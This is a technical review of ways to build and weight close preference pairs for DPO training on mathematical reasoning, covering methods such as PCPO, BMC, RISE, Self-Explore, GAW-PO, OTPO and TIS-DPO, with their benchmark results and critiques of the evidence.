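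By Wang's rule, the standard error is about 0.9 points for question answering and 0.6 for mathematics, so the 2.1-point gain from rewriting in question answering is probably real, but the 0.8-point gain in mathematics could be chance. Some of the benefit may also come from removing a difference in style between two writers, a difference that PCPO's pairs don't have.

It seems easier for a model to correct a wrong answer than to worsen a right one. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 make the chosen response worse, using the rejected one as a guide. With BMC's loss, the mathematics average was 48.7 on these edited pairs and 48.8 on the original pairs, so the edits didn't help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models, which developers train to write well, have trouble imitating the subtle errors of a real wrong answer.

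An experiment on chat suggests that how a pair became close matters more than how close it is. Jiang and colleagues sorted 60,000 pairs by edit distance, scaled for length, then split them into six equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The closest group, with an average distance of 0.57, gave a win rate of 7.7% on AlpacaEval, the lowest of the six. GPT-4's rewriting brought the third group's average distance from 0.73 down to 0.56, almost the same as the closest group's, and raised its win rate from 10.5% to 12.5%. The prompts and the quality of the chosen responses also differed between these two groups, but the likely reason for the gap in win rates is that many naturally close chat responses are about equally good, whereas GPT-4 edited each response to improve it.

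### Revisions by a stronger model

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea without reference answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of each answer, and used the revisions as the chosen responses. They compared these pairs with pairs of Llama's own answers judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and with pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch.

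Revision produced pairs that were only slightly closer than two of Llama's own answers. On average, the two responses in a revised pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two of Llama's own answers and 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer from scratch.

The next table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a test with questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. Each cell gives the change for the best of 18 checkpoints, followed by the average over all 18 in brackets. The APO-zero loss separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, instead of only widening the gap between them.

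| Chosen response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) |
| The better of two Llama answers | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) |

Under either loss, revisions did much better than fresh answers by the same strong model, which is good evidence that needless differences do harm. But under plain DPO, revisions did worse than pairs of Llama's own answers. On a later version of the test, the two did equally well under DPO, and revisions were only slightly ahead under APO-zero. So the large gain of 7.65 points depended on the loss and on choosing the best checkpoint by its test score.

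The poor result with DPO may be partly because Llama was unlikely to produce the revisions itself. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, and after training, the model still gave its original answers a higher probability than GPT-4 Turbo's revisions. A loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response is a better fit for text the model is unlikely to write.

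### Adding a mistake to a right answer

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits in the other direction, from right to wrong, without using a stronger model. Its method, RISE, has the model sample five solutions to a problem and takes one right and one wrong solution at random. The same model then rewrites each step of the right solution with a deliberate mistake, such as changing a number, leaving out a term or swapping two parts of a calculation. These edits alter only about ten tokens per step, and a filter removes any above a maximum edit distance.

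RISE trains on one or more of these edited steps and on the ordinary pair of complete solutions. For an edited step, the earlier right steps go into the prompt. The loss includes an NLL term that switches on only when a chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. The results were:

| Training pairs | Qwen2-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2-7B: MATH | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH |
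|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Complete solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Both, without the NLL term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

Pairs made by editing steps worked about as well as sampled pairs, so written pairs can replace found ones here. Using both improved scores by up to another 1.7 points, but it also meant more training pairs per problem. A run with two sampled pairs per problem would have shown whether the gain came from the editing or from the extra pairs. Qwen did best with one edited step per problem and Llama with three, so more editing wasn't always better.

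These pairs are almost identical, so they should be at high risk of likelihood displacement. Yet removing the NLL term lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The drop may have been small because each response is a single step, which leaves little shared text after the mistake.

Xu and colleagues assume that practically any change to a number or symbol makes a step wrong, and they don't check the edited steps. That's usually true, but swapping the numbers in 3 × 4 leaves the step correct. A larger worry is that the model might never make the mistake that was written for it. Halving a wrong token's probability from 0.4 to 0.2 increases the chosen response's lead over the rejected one by the same amount as halving it from 0.001 to 0.0005, but only the first change prevents many mistakes. On MATH, RISE reduced substitution and omission errors while ordinary DPO did not, so at least some of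 RISE's invented mistakes were realistic.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, write wrong answers for ARC, a family of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The correct grid is the chosen response, and the rejected response is a wrong grid that should look plausible. To make the wrong grid, they shift, thicken or otherwise distort the correct one, reverse part of a program that solves the puzzle, or have GPT-5.4 rewrite the puzzle's rule into something close to the opposite.

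DPO on these pairs raised accuracy by an average of 2.48 points across three models and six tests. On ARC-AGI-1, the original test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 96.25% to 97.00%. The average gain is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever kind of distortion worked best for each model and test. Any single kind gave an average gain of about 1.7 to 2.0 points. Yang, Li and Wang compare their models only with versions that had no preference training, so they don't show that invented near misses work better than the model's own wrong grids.

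Their results are some evidence against displacement. The trained models produced more correct candidate grids and also chose better among them. If DPO on near-identical grids had mainly suppressed the correct ones, the number of correct candidates should have fallen.

### Branching at the first wrong step

Hwang and colleagues' method, Self-Explore, finds where a wrong solution became hard to save and then has the model continue correctly from just before that point. It works as follows:

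1. Fine-tune the model on its own correct solutions. The result serves as the explorer, the reference model and the starting point for DPO.
2. Take a pair of complete solutions, one right and one wrong. (Hwang and colleagues use the distant pairs described earlier.)
3. After each step of the wrong solution, sample four continuations. The first step from which none of the four reaches the right answer counts as the first wrong step. If there is no such step, discard the pair.
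4. Put the problem and all the steps before the first wrong step into the prompt.
5. Reject only the wrong step. As the chosen response, take a random correct continuation from the same point, all the way to the answer. If the very first step is wrong, use the original right solution instead.

In the school word problem where the solution adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it, DPO would then penalise only the step with the addition.

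The search doesn't always find a real error. If a model has an even chance of finishing correctly from a sound step, all four continuations will fail one time in 16. Over five such steps, the chance that at least one looks wrong is 28%. More continuations make this less likely, and on MATH the average position of the first step judged wrong moved from 1.86 with four continuations to 3.13 with 32. But accuracy didn't improve, and on MATH it fell from 17.48% to 17.10% for Mistral-7B. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a step from which the model rarely succeeds is worth avoiding even if it is sound.

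The position of 1.86 also means that, on average, less than one full step came before the branch. Many of the MATH pairs therefore shared only a short beginning, or none.

For DeepSeek-Math, they tried several versions of the pairs:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | Complete solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Complete continuation | Complete continuation | 75.89 | 36.82 |
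| One right step | One wrong step | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Complete continuation | One wrong step | 78.47 | 37.68 |

Self-Explore, in the last row, beat complete-solution pairs by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH, both well outside the sampling error. Branching alone, in the second row, added 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH. Cutting the rejected response after its first wrong step added another 2.6 and 0.9. So most of the gain on GSM8K seems to have come from leaving the later steps out of the rejected response.

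Short rejected responses may also reduce displacement, which Razin and colleagues linked to pairs in which the rejected response was the longer one. Ending the rejected response at the step containing the error removes any later text it might share with the chosen response.

The complete-solution pairs in this comparison, however, were as far apart as possible, so the results don't show whether Self-Explore would beat most-similar pairing.

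### Step-DPO and the choice of a single step

The third row of the table has the same form as Step-DPO, a 2024 method by Lai and colleagues. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes Step-DPO as starting from a problem and a series of correct steps, then making the correct next step more likely and the incorrect one less likely. Step-DPO also targets the first error, but its chosen response stops after one step. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, stopping there lowered the score by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH.

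Step-DPO also needs outside help, because it relies on stronger language models to tell right steps from wrong ones (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4 provided the labels. In their comparison on MATH, RISE scored higher than Step-DPO with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model (59.9% to 55.8%), but Step-DPO scored higher with the 72-billion-parameter model (70.8% to 69.8%).

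*CPL* (2024) argues that Self-Explore and Step-DPO explore too little of the solution space because they look for the first error and sample a replacement. They therefore don't teach the model to choose between two correct steps when one makes the problem much easier.

*GPO* (2025) gives a theory of branched pairs that covers such choices. Suppose the reference model writes the common beginning and both next steps, and preferences follow each step's advantage $A$, which is how much better it is than the model's average step at that point. The best model under DPO then also maximises the log-probability of the steps, with each step weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a step with an advantage of 0.3 gets 3.3 times the weight of one with −0.3. The proof assumes that both steps come from the reference model, which is roughly true of Self-Explore but not of GPT-4's corrections or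 deliberate mistakes.

### Does it matter where the common beginning goes?

If two solutions share an opening, researchers can leave it in both responses or move it into the prompt. Both choices give the same gradient in plain DPO because the shared terms cancel. But the choice can change how other parts of a training method behave.

When two 200-token solutions share their first 150 tokens, that opening makes up three-quarters of the tokens that IRPO's NLL term promotes. Moving the opening into the prompt limits the term to the last 50 tokens and, because the term is divided by length, gives each of them four times the weight. In APO-zero, the gradients on an opening left in the responses cancel at the start of training, but not once the two implicit rewards have moved by different amounts. In PCPO, moving the opening would remove the 0.75 that it contributes to the pair-weighted score,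 so the weight would depend only on the text that differs.

Zhao, Min and colleagues, in *Beyond Step Pruning* (2026), argue that shared openings confuse DPO because it expects a large gap in likelihood between the two responses. This can't be right for identical openings under plain DPO, because their likelihoods cancel. However, the three solutions in their example all begin by expanding an expression with the binomial theorem, but their wording differs by the second word at the latest. The likelihoods of paraphrases like these don't cancel, so DPO does train on differences that have nothing to do with the answer.

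Their remedy, ISLA, starts from problems that a model failed in all eight attempts, which would give PCPO no pairs at all. It splits a reference solution into steps, puts the first few in the prompt and asks the model for the next. The reference step is the chosen response and the model's step is the rejected one. ISLA then keeps the steps that most improve the model's chance of reaching the answer and that the model finds hard to predict. These are average accuracies over six mathematics tests:

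| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 48.6 |
| DPO on complete solutions | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| DPO on all steps | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| DPO on a random 12% of step data | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| ISLA's 12% of step data | 46.1 | 55.0 |

Selecting steps clearly worked better than choosing them at random. But the experiment doesn't test the argument about shared openings, because each complete-solution pair consists of a reference solution and one by the model, and these rarely share a long opening. ISLA also never checks that the model's next step is wrong, so it may reject a sound step just because it differs from the reference.

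Jiang and colleagues tried pairs in which both responses share an opening. They had their model continue from the start of a correct solution and used the result as the rejected response. This gave 47.8% on mathematics, against 48.3% for ordinary DPO pairs, a difference within the likely error. They attribute the lack of improvement to superficial similarity. Another possible explanation is that some of the rejected responses were correct, as the paper doesn't mention checking their answers. Self-Explore avoids this problem by rejecting a step only after four attempts to continue from it have failed.

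### Found and written pairs compared

| | PCPO | BMC | RISE | Self-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the pair becomes close | Selection from samples | Small corrections to the wrong answer | About ten changed tokens in a step | Same text up to the first wrong step |
| Writer of the chosen response | The model | The model, corrected by GPT-4 | The model | The model |
| Origin of the mistake | Natural | Natural | Deliberate | Natural |
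| Extra cost | 1.2 of 8.9 hours | $228 for 40,000 mathematics problems | One edit per step | 2.7 of 41.2 GPU hours |
| Stronger model | No | Yes | No | No |

BMC may produce the most precise contrast, since it keeps the model's real mistake and changes little else. The full method also scored almost as well on mathematics with the open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the editor (49.4%) as with GPT-4 (49.6%). But that Llama model is still ten times the size of the model being trained, and a team training the strongest available model would have no better editor to use.

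Using a stronger model to write the continuations isn't always an advantage. On a smaller set of 5,800 pairs, Hwang and colleagues had different models write the correct continuations for Mistral-7B. Training on Mistral's own continuations gave 68.5% on GSM8K, compared with 66.8% for those of DeepSeek-Math, which is better at mathematics. GPT-4's continuations gave the highest score, 69.1%, but GPT-4 had instructions to keep the style of the earlier steps. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the order is uncertain, but it fits the view that DPO works better when the chosen text is close to what the model being trained would write.

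For mathematics, branching looks like the most practical way to make close pairs. It uses real mistakes, requires no stronger model and adds only 7% to the computing time. It could also supply a partner in PCPO whenever the best sampled match scores poorly. Problems that the model can't solve even from a good beginning would still need a reference solution or a stronger model.

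## Does weighting pairs or tokens by similarity help?

Researchers can also weight each preference pair, or each token within it, during training. There is little evidence that basing these weights on similarity helps with mathematics. PCPO's similarity weights made no clear difference when applied to pairs it had already selected. In the most informative test of token weights, giving every rejected token the same reduced weight worked as well on mathematics as setting the weights token by token.

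### PCPO's weighted loss

Selecting a pair and weighting it are separate steps, and one can help without the other. A weight changes how far the contrast within a pair moves the model relative to other pairs, but not the contrast itself.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama on PCPO's pairs with plain DPO and with their full loss, which adds a similarity weight and an NLL term to DPO. They present the difference between the two results as the benefit of the full loss. A run from another of their experiments helps to separate the effects of the two additions, because it used PCPO's pairs for one round with DPO and an NLL term but no similarity weight. Each cell gives greedy accuracy followed by majority-vote accuracy.

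| Test | Round 1: DPO | Round 1: DPO with NLL term | Round 1: full weighted loss | Round 2: DPO | Round 2: full weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.6 / 87.9 | 80.0 / 87.3 | 80.1 / 87.8 | 81.9 / 89.0 | 82.8 / 88.9 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 / 38.4 | 30.6 / 37.4 | 32.2 / 36.6 | 31.8 / 39.8 | 33.2 / 38.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4 / 11.0 | 7.4 / 10.7 | 7.9 / 9.5 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 9.5 / 11.7 |
| AMC23 | 7.5 / 10.0 or 15.0 | 5.0 / 22.5 | 15.0 / 22.5 | 7.5 / 15.0 | 10.0 / 20.0 |

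After two rounds, using greedy decoding, the model trained with the full loss solved about 21 more of the 2,534 problems across the four tests than the DPO model did. With voting, it solved about nine fewer. The standard error is close to 19 problems in both cases, so either difference could be due to chance.

In the first round, the full loss differs from DPO with the NLL term only in the weight. With the weight, the model got about 16 more answers right in greedy decoding and about five fewer in voting, which is again within the likely error. Greedy accuracy rose and voting accuracy fell in both comparisons. This might mean the full loss makes the model favour its most likely answer more strongly without solving more problems, but two noisy comparisons aren't enough to establish this.

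Yang and colleagues also report that the implicit rewards of chosen responses rise more during training with the full loss than with DPO. They attribute this to more efficient learning from the pairs, but the NLL term alone could produce the same rise.

A better control would keep PCPO's pairs but randomly shuffle the weights among them. If the model performed just as well, that would suggest that basing the weights on similarity doesn't help.

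### How much do the weights vary?

The weights may matter little because the selected pairs have similar scores. In the DVD problem, the two selected pairs scored 0.791 and 0.793, so their weights were almost equal. The pairs that PCPO did not select scored much lower, so the selection step had much larger score differences to use.

These scores come from a single problem, and weights will vary more across problems. But even if they ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, the most similar pair would count only 1.8 times as much as the least similar one. DPO's own $\sigma$ factor varies more. In the worked example at the start, it fell from 0.50 to 0.12 as the chosen response's implicit reward rose above the rejected one's.

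PCPO's weights may also vary too little between pairs to exploit closeness, even if closeness is valuable. Suppose all differences in wording are noise, and the variance of this noise grows in proportion to the share of tokens without a match. The best weight is then inversely proportional to that share, so a pair with 5% of its tokens unmatched should count four times as much as a pair with 20% unmatched. PCPO gives these two pairs weights of 0.95 and 0.80, a ratio of only about 1.2, if their matched tokens agree perfectly.

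However, steeper weights would also favour pairs that share a lot of text after the mistake, and likelihood displacement is most likely to arise in those pairs.

### Weighting pairs by quality

Other methods weight pairs by quality instead, much as ScPO does with its votes. *GapPO*, by Chang, Sun and colleagues, multiplies each pair's training signal by the difference between the two responses' quality scores. A pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 gets a weight of 3.6, while a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9 gets 0.3. The reasoning is that a small gap often reflects a noisy rating rather than a real preference. GapPO did better than four other preference methods on UltraFeedback's chat pairs, with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was how accurately the trained model ranks responses, which is a different skill from writing correct solutions.

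Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-DPO*, argue that quality alone is a poor guide because the model may already have learned the best pairs. Training hard on those pairs can then lead to overfitting. They multiply two weights:

$$w = \sigma\big(\eta\,(S_w - S_l)\big)\cdot w_{\mathrm{perf}}$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are quality scores from people, a strong language model or a reward model, and $\eta$ is a scaling constant. The second weight, $w_{\mathrm{perf}}$, shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises further above the rejected response's. DPO's $\sigma$ factor already has a similar effect, which Omni-DPO strengthens. The loss also includes an NLL term for good responses that are still difficult for the model.

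The quality weight varies much less than GapPO's. It lies between 0.5 and 1 when the chosen response has the higher score, so among such pairs it can make one count at most twice as much as another.

Peng and colleagues report that Omni-DPO beat the baseline methods on every mathematics benchmark they used. This is better evidence on reasoning than there is for GapPO, but they compared complete methods, so the gain could come from any of Omni-DPO's three additions. Omni-DPO also doesn't measure similarity, so the result isn't evidence that weighting by similarity helps.

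If answers were scored only as right or wrong, both methods would give every right–wrong pair the same quality weight, so they need graded scores to be useful for pairs like PCPO's.

### Weights on single tokens

A pair weight treats the step with the mistake and the sound steps before it alike. Token weights can distinguish them. In the DPO loss, they turn the difference between the two implicit rewards into

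$$\beta\sum_i a_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})}-\beta\sum_j b_j \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,j}\mid x,y_{l,<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x,y_{l,<j})}$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of the chosen response's $i$th token and $b_j$ that of the rejected response's $j$th. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1.

The tokens of a shared opening cancel in plain DPO, but with token weights they cancel only if each has the same weight in both responses. If a shared token has a weight of 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, training raises its probability with a net weight of 0.5. In a pair with a 150-token shared opening, these net weights could together outweigh the few tokens that differ.

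### GAW-PO and its controls

The broadest evidence on reasoning comes from *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), which reweights only the rejected tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues object that DPO penalises everything in a wrong solution, including correct arithmetic that the model should keep. This is true of sound text after the first difference between the two responses, but not of an identical opening, where the push from the chosen response cancels the penalty.

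For each rejected token, GAW-PO computes the gradient of its log-probability and takes the inner product with the chosen response's gradient. It does the same with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset, and keeps the larger of the two results as the token's alignment score $s_t$. The weight is

$$b_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

so tokens that pull in the same direction as the chosen response get a smaller penalty, and tokens that pull against it keep more of theirs. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore does two things at once: it roughly halves the total penalty, and it distributes the rest unevenly, by a factor of 2.7 at most.

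Both changes work against likelihood displacement. With weighted rejected tokens, the change in the chosen response after one small step becomes

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\Big(\|g_w\|^2-\sum_t b_t\langle g_w,g_t\rangle\Big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the rejected response's $t$th token. Take the earlier two-weight example in which the chosen response fell, with $g_w=(3,0)$ and $g_l=(4,1)$, and suppose that the rejected gradient is the sum of two tokens' gradients, (5, 0) and (−1, 1). Their inner products with $g_w$ are 15 and −3. If we leave out the dataset average and GAW-PO's rescaling of the chosen gradient, the results are:

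| Weights on the two rejected tokens | Change in chosen response |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (DPO) | −0.03 |
| 0.41 and 0.41 | +0.04 |
| 0.27 and 0.55 (GAW-PO) | +0.07 |

Reducing both weights equally is already enough to turn the fall into a rise. Aiming the reduction at the aligned token adds less.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 general preference pairs. They also trained it with three other token-weighting methods. TIS-DPO estimates a reward for each token. TI-DPO gives more weight to tokens to which the output is most sensitive, and extra weight to certain positions. AAO lowers the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. The mathematics column below gives the average score on four tests: MATH, Omega 500 and two years of AIME, an American competition.

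| Method | Learning rate, relative to DPO's | MATH | Mathematics average | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 67.7 | 23.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 41.0 |
| AAO | 1 | 68.6 | 23.8 | 40.5 |
| TIS-DPO | 1 | 69.4 | 24.2 | 41.3 |
| TI-DPO | 2.5 | 69.3 | 24.1 | 40.9 |
| GAW-PO | 5 | 70.4 | 24.3 | 42.0 |

Much of GAW-PO's lead over DPO in the table may come from its learning rate, which was five times DPO's. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained both methods at the higher rate and varied $\beta$, the two behaved similarly at the larger values of $\beta$, including 0.1, the value used for the scores in the table.

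The methods' results differed when $\beta$ was small, which lets the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about 0.02, but at 0.002 the DPO-trained model lost almost all its ability. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where its mathematics average was 30.8. To test whether it mattered which tokens got which weights, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls at this setting. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average weight, and the other gave each a random weight between 0 and 1.

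| Rejected-token weights | MATH | Mathematics average | Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | HumanEval+ (code) | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 76.6 | 30.8 | 67.8 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| All equal | 76.7 | 31.0 | 65.0 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 76.6 | 31.0 | 64.0 | 53.9 | 44.5 |

On mathematics, random weights did as well as GAW-PO's. The improvement there seems to have come from the smaller total penalty on the rejected response, which made a much lower $\beta$ usable. Choosing the tokens carefully helped on other tasks, especially code. HumanEval+ alone accounts for more than half of GAW-PO's lead over equal weights in the overall average.

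The placement of the weights could matter more for pairs like PCPO's, which are right and wrong solutions to the same problem, than for these general preference pairs. But PCPO uses a $\beta$ of 0.5, which is even further into the range where GAW-PO and DPO did about equally well.

Computing GAW-PO's weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though the same weights can be reused for many runs. Equal weights don't need this computation, so they are the obvious thing to try first in mathematics.

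### OTPO: raising what the responses share

In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to tokens on which the two responses agree, which they compare to a majority vote. For example, if two answers to "What is the capital of France?" both name Paris but differ in their asides, the shared part is probably what the question was about.

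Their method, OTPO, computes token weights by finding a plan that moves weight from the chosen response's tokens to the rejected response's tokens over as little distance as possible. Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the weight moved from the chosen response's $i$th token to the rejected response's $j$th, and $M_{ij}$ the distance between those tokens' hidden embeddings in the model's last layer. OTPO minimises $\sum_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}$, plus penalties that keep the plan spread out and the token weights near 1. The chosen response's $i$th token gets the weight $a_i = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}$, and the rejected response's $j$th token gets $b_j = \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}$. A token with a close counterpart in the other response gets a high weight, because moving weight between the two adds little to the sum. Finally, OTPO rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the length of the shorter response.

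That rescaling explains most of OTPO's gain in chat. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Token weights | Total weight of each response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO) | Its own length | 48.14 |
| Optimal transport | Its own length | 48.51 |
| Equal | Length of the shorter response | 52.60 |
| Optimal transport (OTPO) | Length of the shorter response | 53.37 |

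Equalising the totals added about 4.5 points, while favouring the shared tokens added less than one point in either case. Without the correction for length, OTPO's win rate was lower than DPO's (47.58% against 51.52%) because its answers were about a sixth shorter.

Li and colleagues also tested the chat-trained models on GSM8K. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 70.5% with OTPO, but only to 75.0% with DPO. SamPO, which equalises the totals by sampling tokens at random, led to almost the same accuracy as OTPO (70.4%), so the drop probably didn't happen because OTPO favours shared tokens. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, OTPO was within 0.2 points of DPO. These results don't show how OTPO would do on pairs of mathematical solutions, but they give no reason to expect an improvement.

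### Estimating which tokens matter

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) estimate how good or bad each token is by comparing a model that leans towards good responses, $\pi^+$, with one that leans towards bad responses, $\pi^-$. In the version that worked best, they trained $\pi^+$ with ordinary DPO and $\pi^-$ with DPO on the same pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The estimated reward of a token is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. A token's weight is the exponential of this reward if the token is in the chosen response, and the exponential of the negative of this reward if it is in the rejected response.

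In the apple problem, suppose "12" has a probability of 0.6 under $\pi^+$ and 0.3 under $\pi^-$. Its weight in the chosen solution is then 2. If "7" has a probability of 0.2 under $\pi^+$ and 0.4 under $\pi^-$, its reward is clipped at the lower limit and its weight in the rejected solution is 1.65. A shared token that is equally likely under both models has a weight of 1 in both solutions and still cancels. But a shared token that is 1.25 times as likely under $\pi^+$ gets a weight of 1.25 in the chosen solution and 0.8 in the rejected one, so training makes it more likely. Unlike plain DPO, TIS-DPO can therefore learn from a shared opening, which can help or hurt.

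Liu and colleagues' main experiments are on safety, helpfulness and summarisation. With Llama 2, the share of safe responses rose from 74.4% under DPO to 96.7% with the estimated weights. Setting all the weights to 1 brought it back to 74.9%, so the estimates clearly mattered. Random weights gave only 21%, but that control is harsher than it sounds. If the researchers drew the weights uniformly between their limits of −0.5 and 1.5, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction.

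A gain this large may depend on the task, since a few words can decide whether a response is safe. When Dutulescu and colleagues reran TIS-DPO with DPO's learning rate, it scored only 0.7 points higher than DPO on MATH.

Lin and colleagues designed their 2024 method, cDPO, for reasoning. It identifies critical tokens, those that lead a solution to a wrong answer, and gives them token-level rewards during training. Like TIS-DPO, it finds these tokens by comparing the probabilities from a positive and a negative model, so it also requires extra training. Such a method could be combined with PCPO, which would select a close pair, and the token weights would then pick out the mistake within it.

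### Attention as a weight

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, weight tokens without training extra models. Their method, AttentionPO, gives the starting model both responses and asks which is better. It then weights each token by its last-layer attention score, which measures how much the model draws on that token when it answers. AttentionPO averages the weights over both orders of presentation and resets the weight of each response's first token, because that token attracts a lot of attention whatever it is. Computing the weights takes two extra passes per pair.

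These weights are so uneven that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most heavily weighted token in a response typically counts about 30 times as much as an average one. The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "False" and parts of negations such as "doesn't".

AttentionPO raised that model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO and 51.3% for OTPO, but it scored slightly below both on Arena-Hard. With a different Llama 3 model, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, AttentionPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval and well above it on Arena-Hard.

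Huang and colleagues leave reasoning to future work. The method could find a mathematical mistake only if the model attended to it while judging. A model that can't do the arithmetic might well attend to the final answers instead, which would then get most of the weight.

### Shared tokens or different ones?

OTPO raises the weight of tokens that the responses share, while AAO lowers it. Like AAO, BMC's loss favours the tokens that differ.

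| Method | Tokens that count more | Evidence on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| OTPO | Those with a counterpart in the other response | GSM8K after chat training: between 4.5 points below DPO and 0.2 above |
| AAO | Those without a counterpart | MATH: 0.1 points below DPO |
| BMC | Those that differ after a small correction | Average of four tests: 0.5 points above DPO on the same pairs |
| TIS-DPO | Those with high estimated reward if chosen, low if rejected | MATH: 0.7 points above DPO |
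| GAW-PO | Rejected tokens that pull against the chosen response | Four tests: no better than equal weights |
| AttentionPO | Those a judge attends to | None |

The disagreement comes partly from the data. Two chat responses may share only their main point and differ otherwise in style, so the shared part is worth emphasising. In a close pair of solutions, the shared part can't explain why one is right and the other wrong. OTPO would probably give the eight common words of the apple solutions nearly equal weights in both, so they would cancel as before. But OTPO's total weight is fixed, so the extra weight on those words has to come from "12" and "7". If those two weights fell to a half, the pair would initially have half its usual effect.

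The choice could matter more for shared text after the mistake. Yuan and colleagues' analysis suggests that these tokens cause the drop in the chosen response's probability, so raising their weights should worsen displacement and lowering them should reduce it. That supports lowering the weights for close pairs, as AAO does, but not AAO's way of measuring similarity. AAO compares tokens without their context, so it can treat a wrong number as shared if the same number appears anywhere in the right solution. Dutulescu and colleagues give an example in which this happens to the operand that makes a calculation wrong. In their own examples, the heaviest weights tend to fall where the rejected response departs from the correct one, and lighter weights fall on the tokens that follow from the error.

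Self-Explore suggests that the position of the first mistake may be a better guide to weighting tokens than similarity. It cuts the rejected response after the first wrong step, which is equivalent to giving every later token a weight of zero. This added 2.6 points on GSM8K, more than any gain over DPO in the table above. But it also removes much of the total penalty on the rejected response, and GAW-PO's controls suggest that reducing the penalty can help by itself. Whether the position of the mistake matters could be tested by training on PCPO's pairs twice, once with a weight of zero on the tokens after the first wrong step, and once with the weights of all rejected tokens reduced equally to give the same total.
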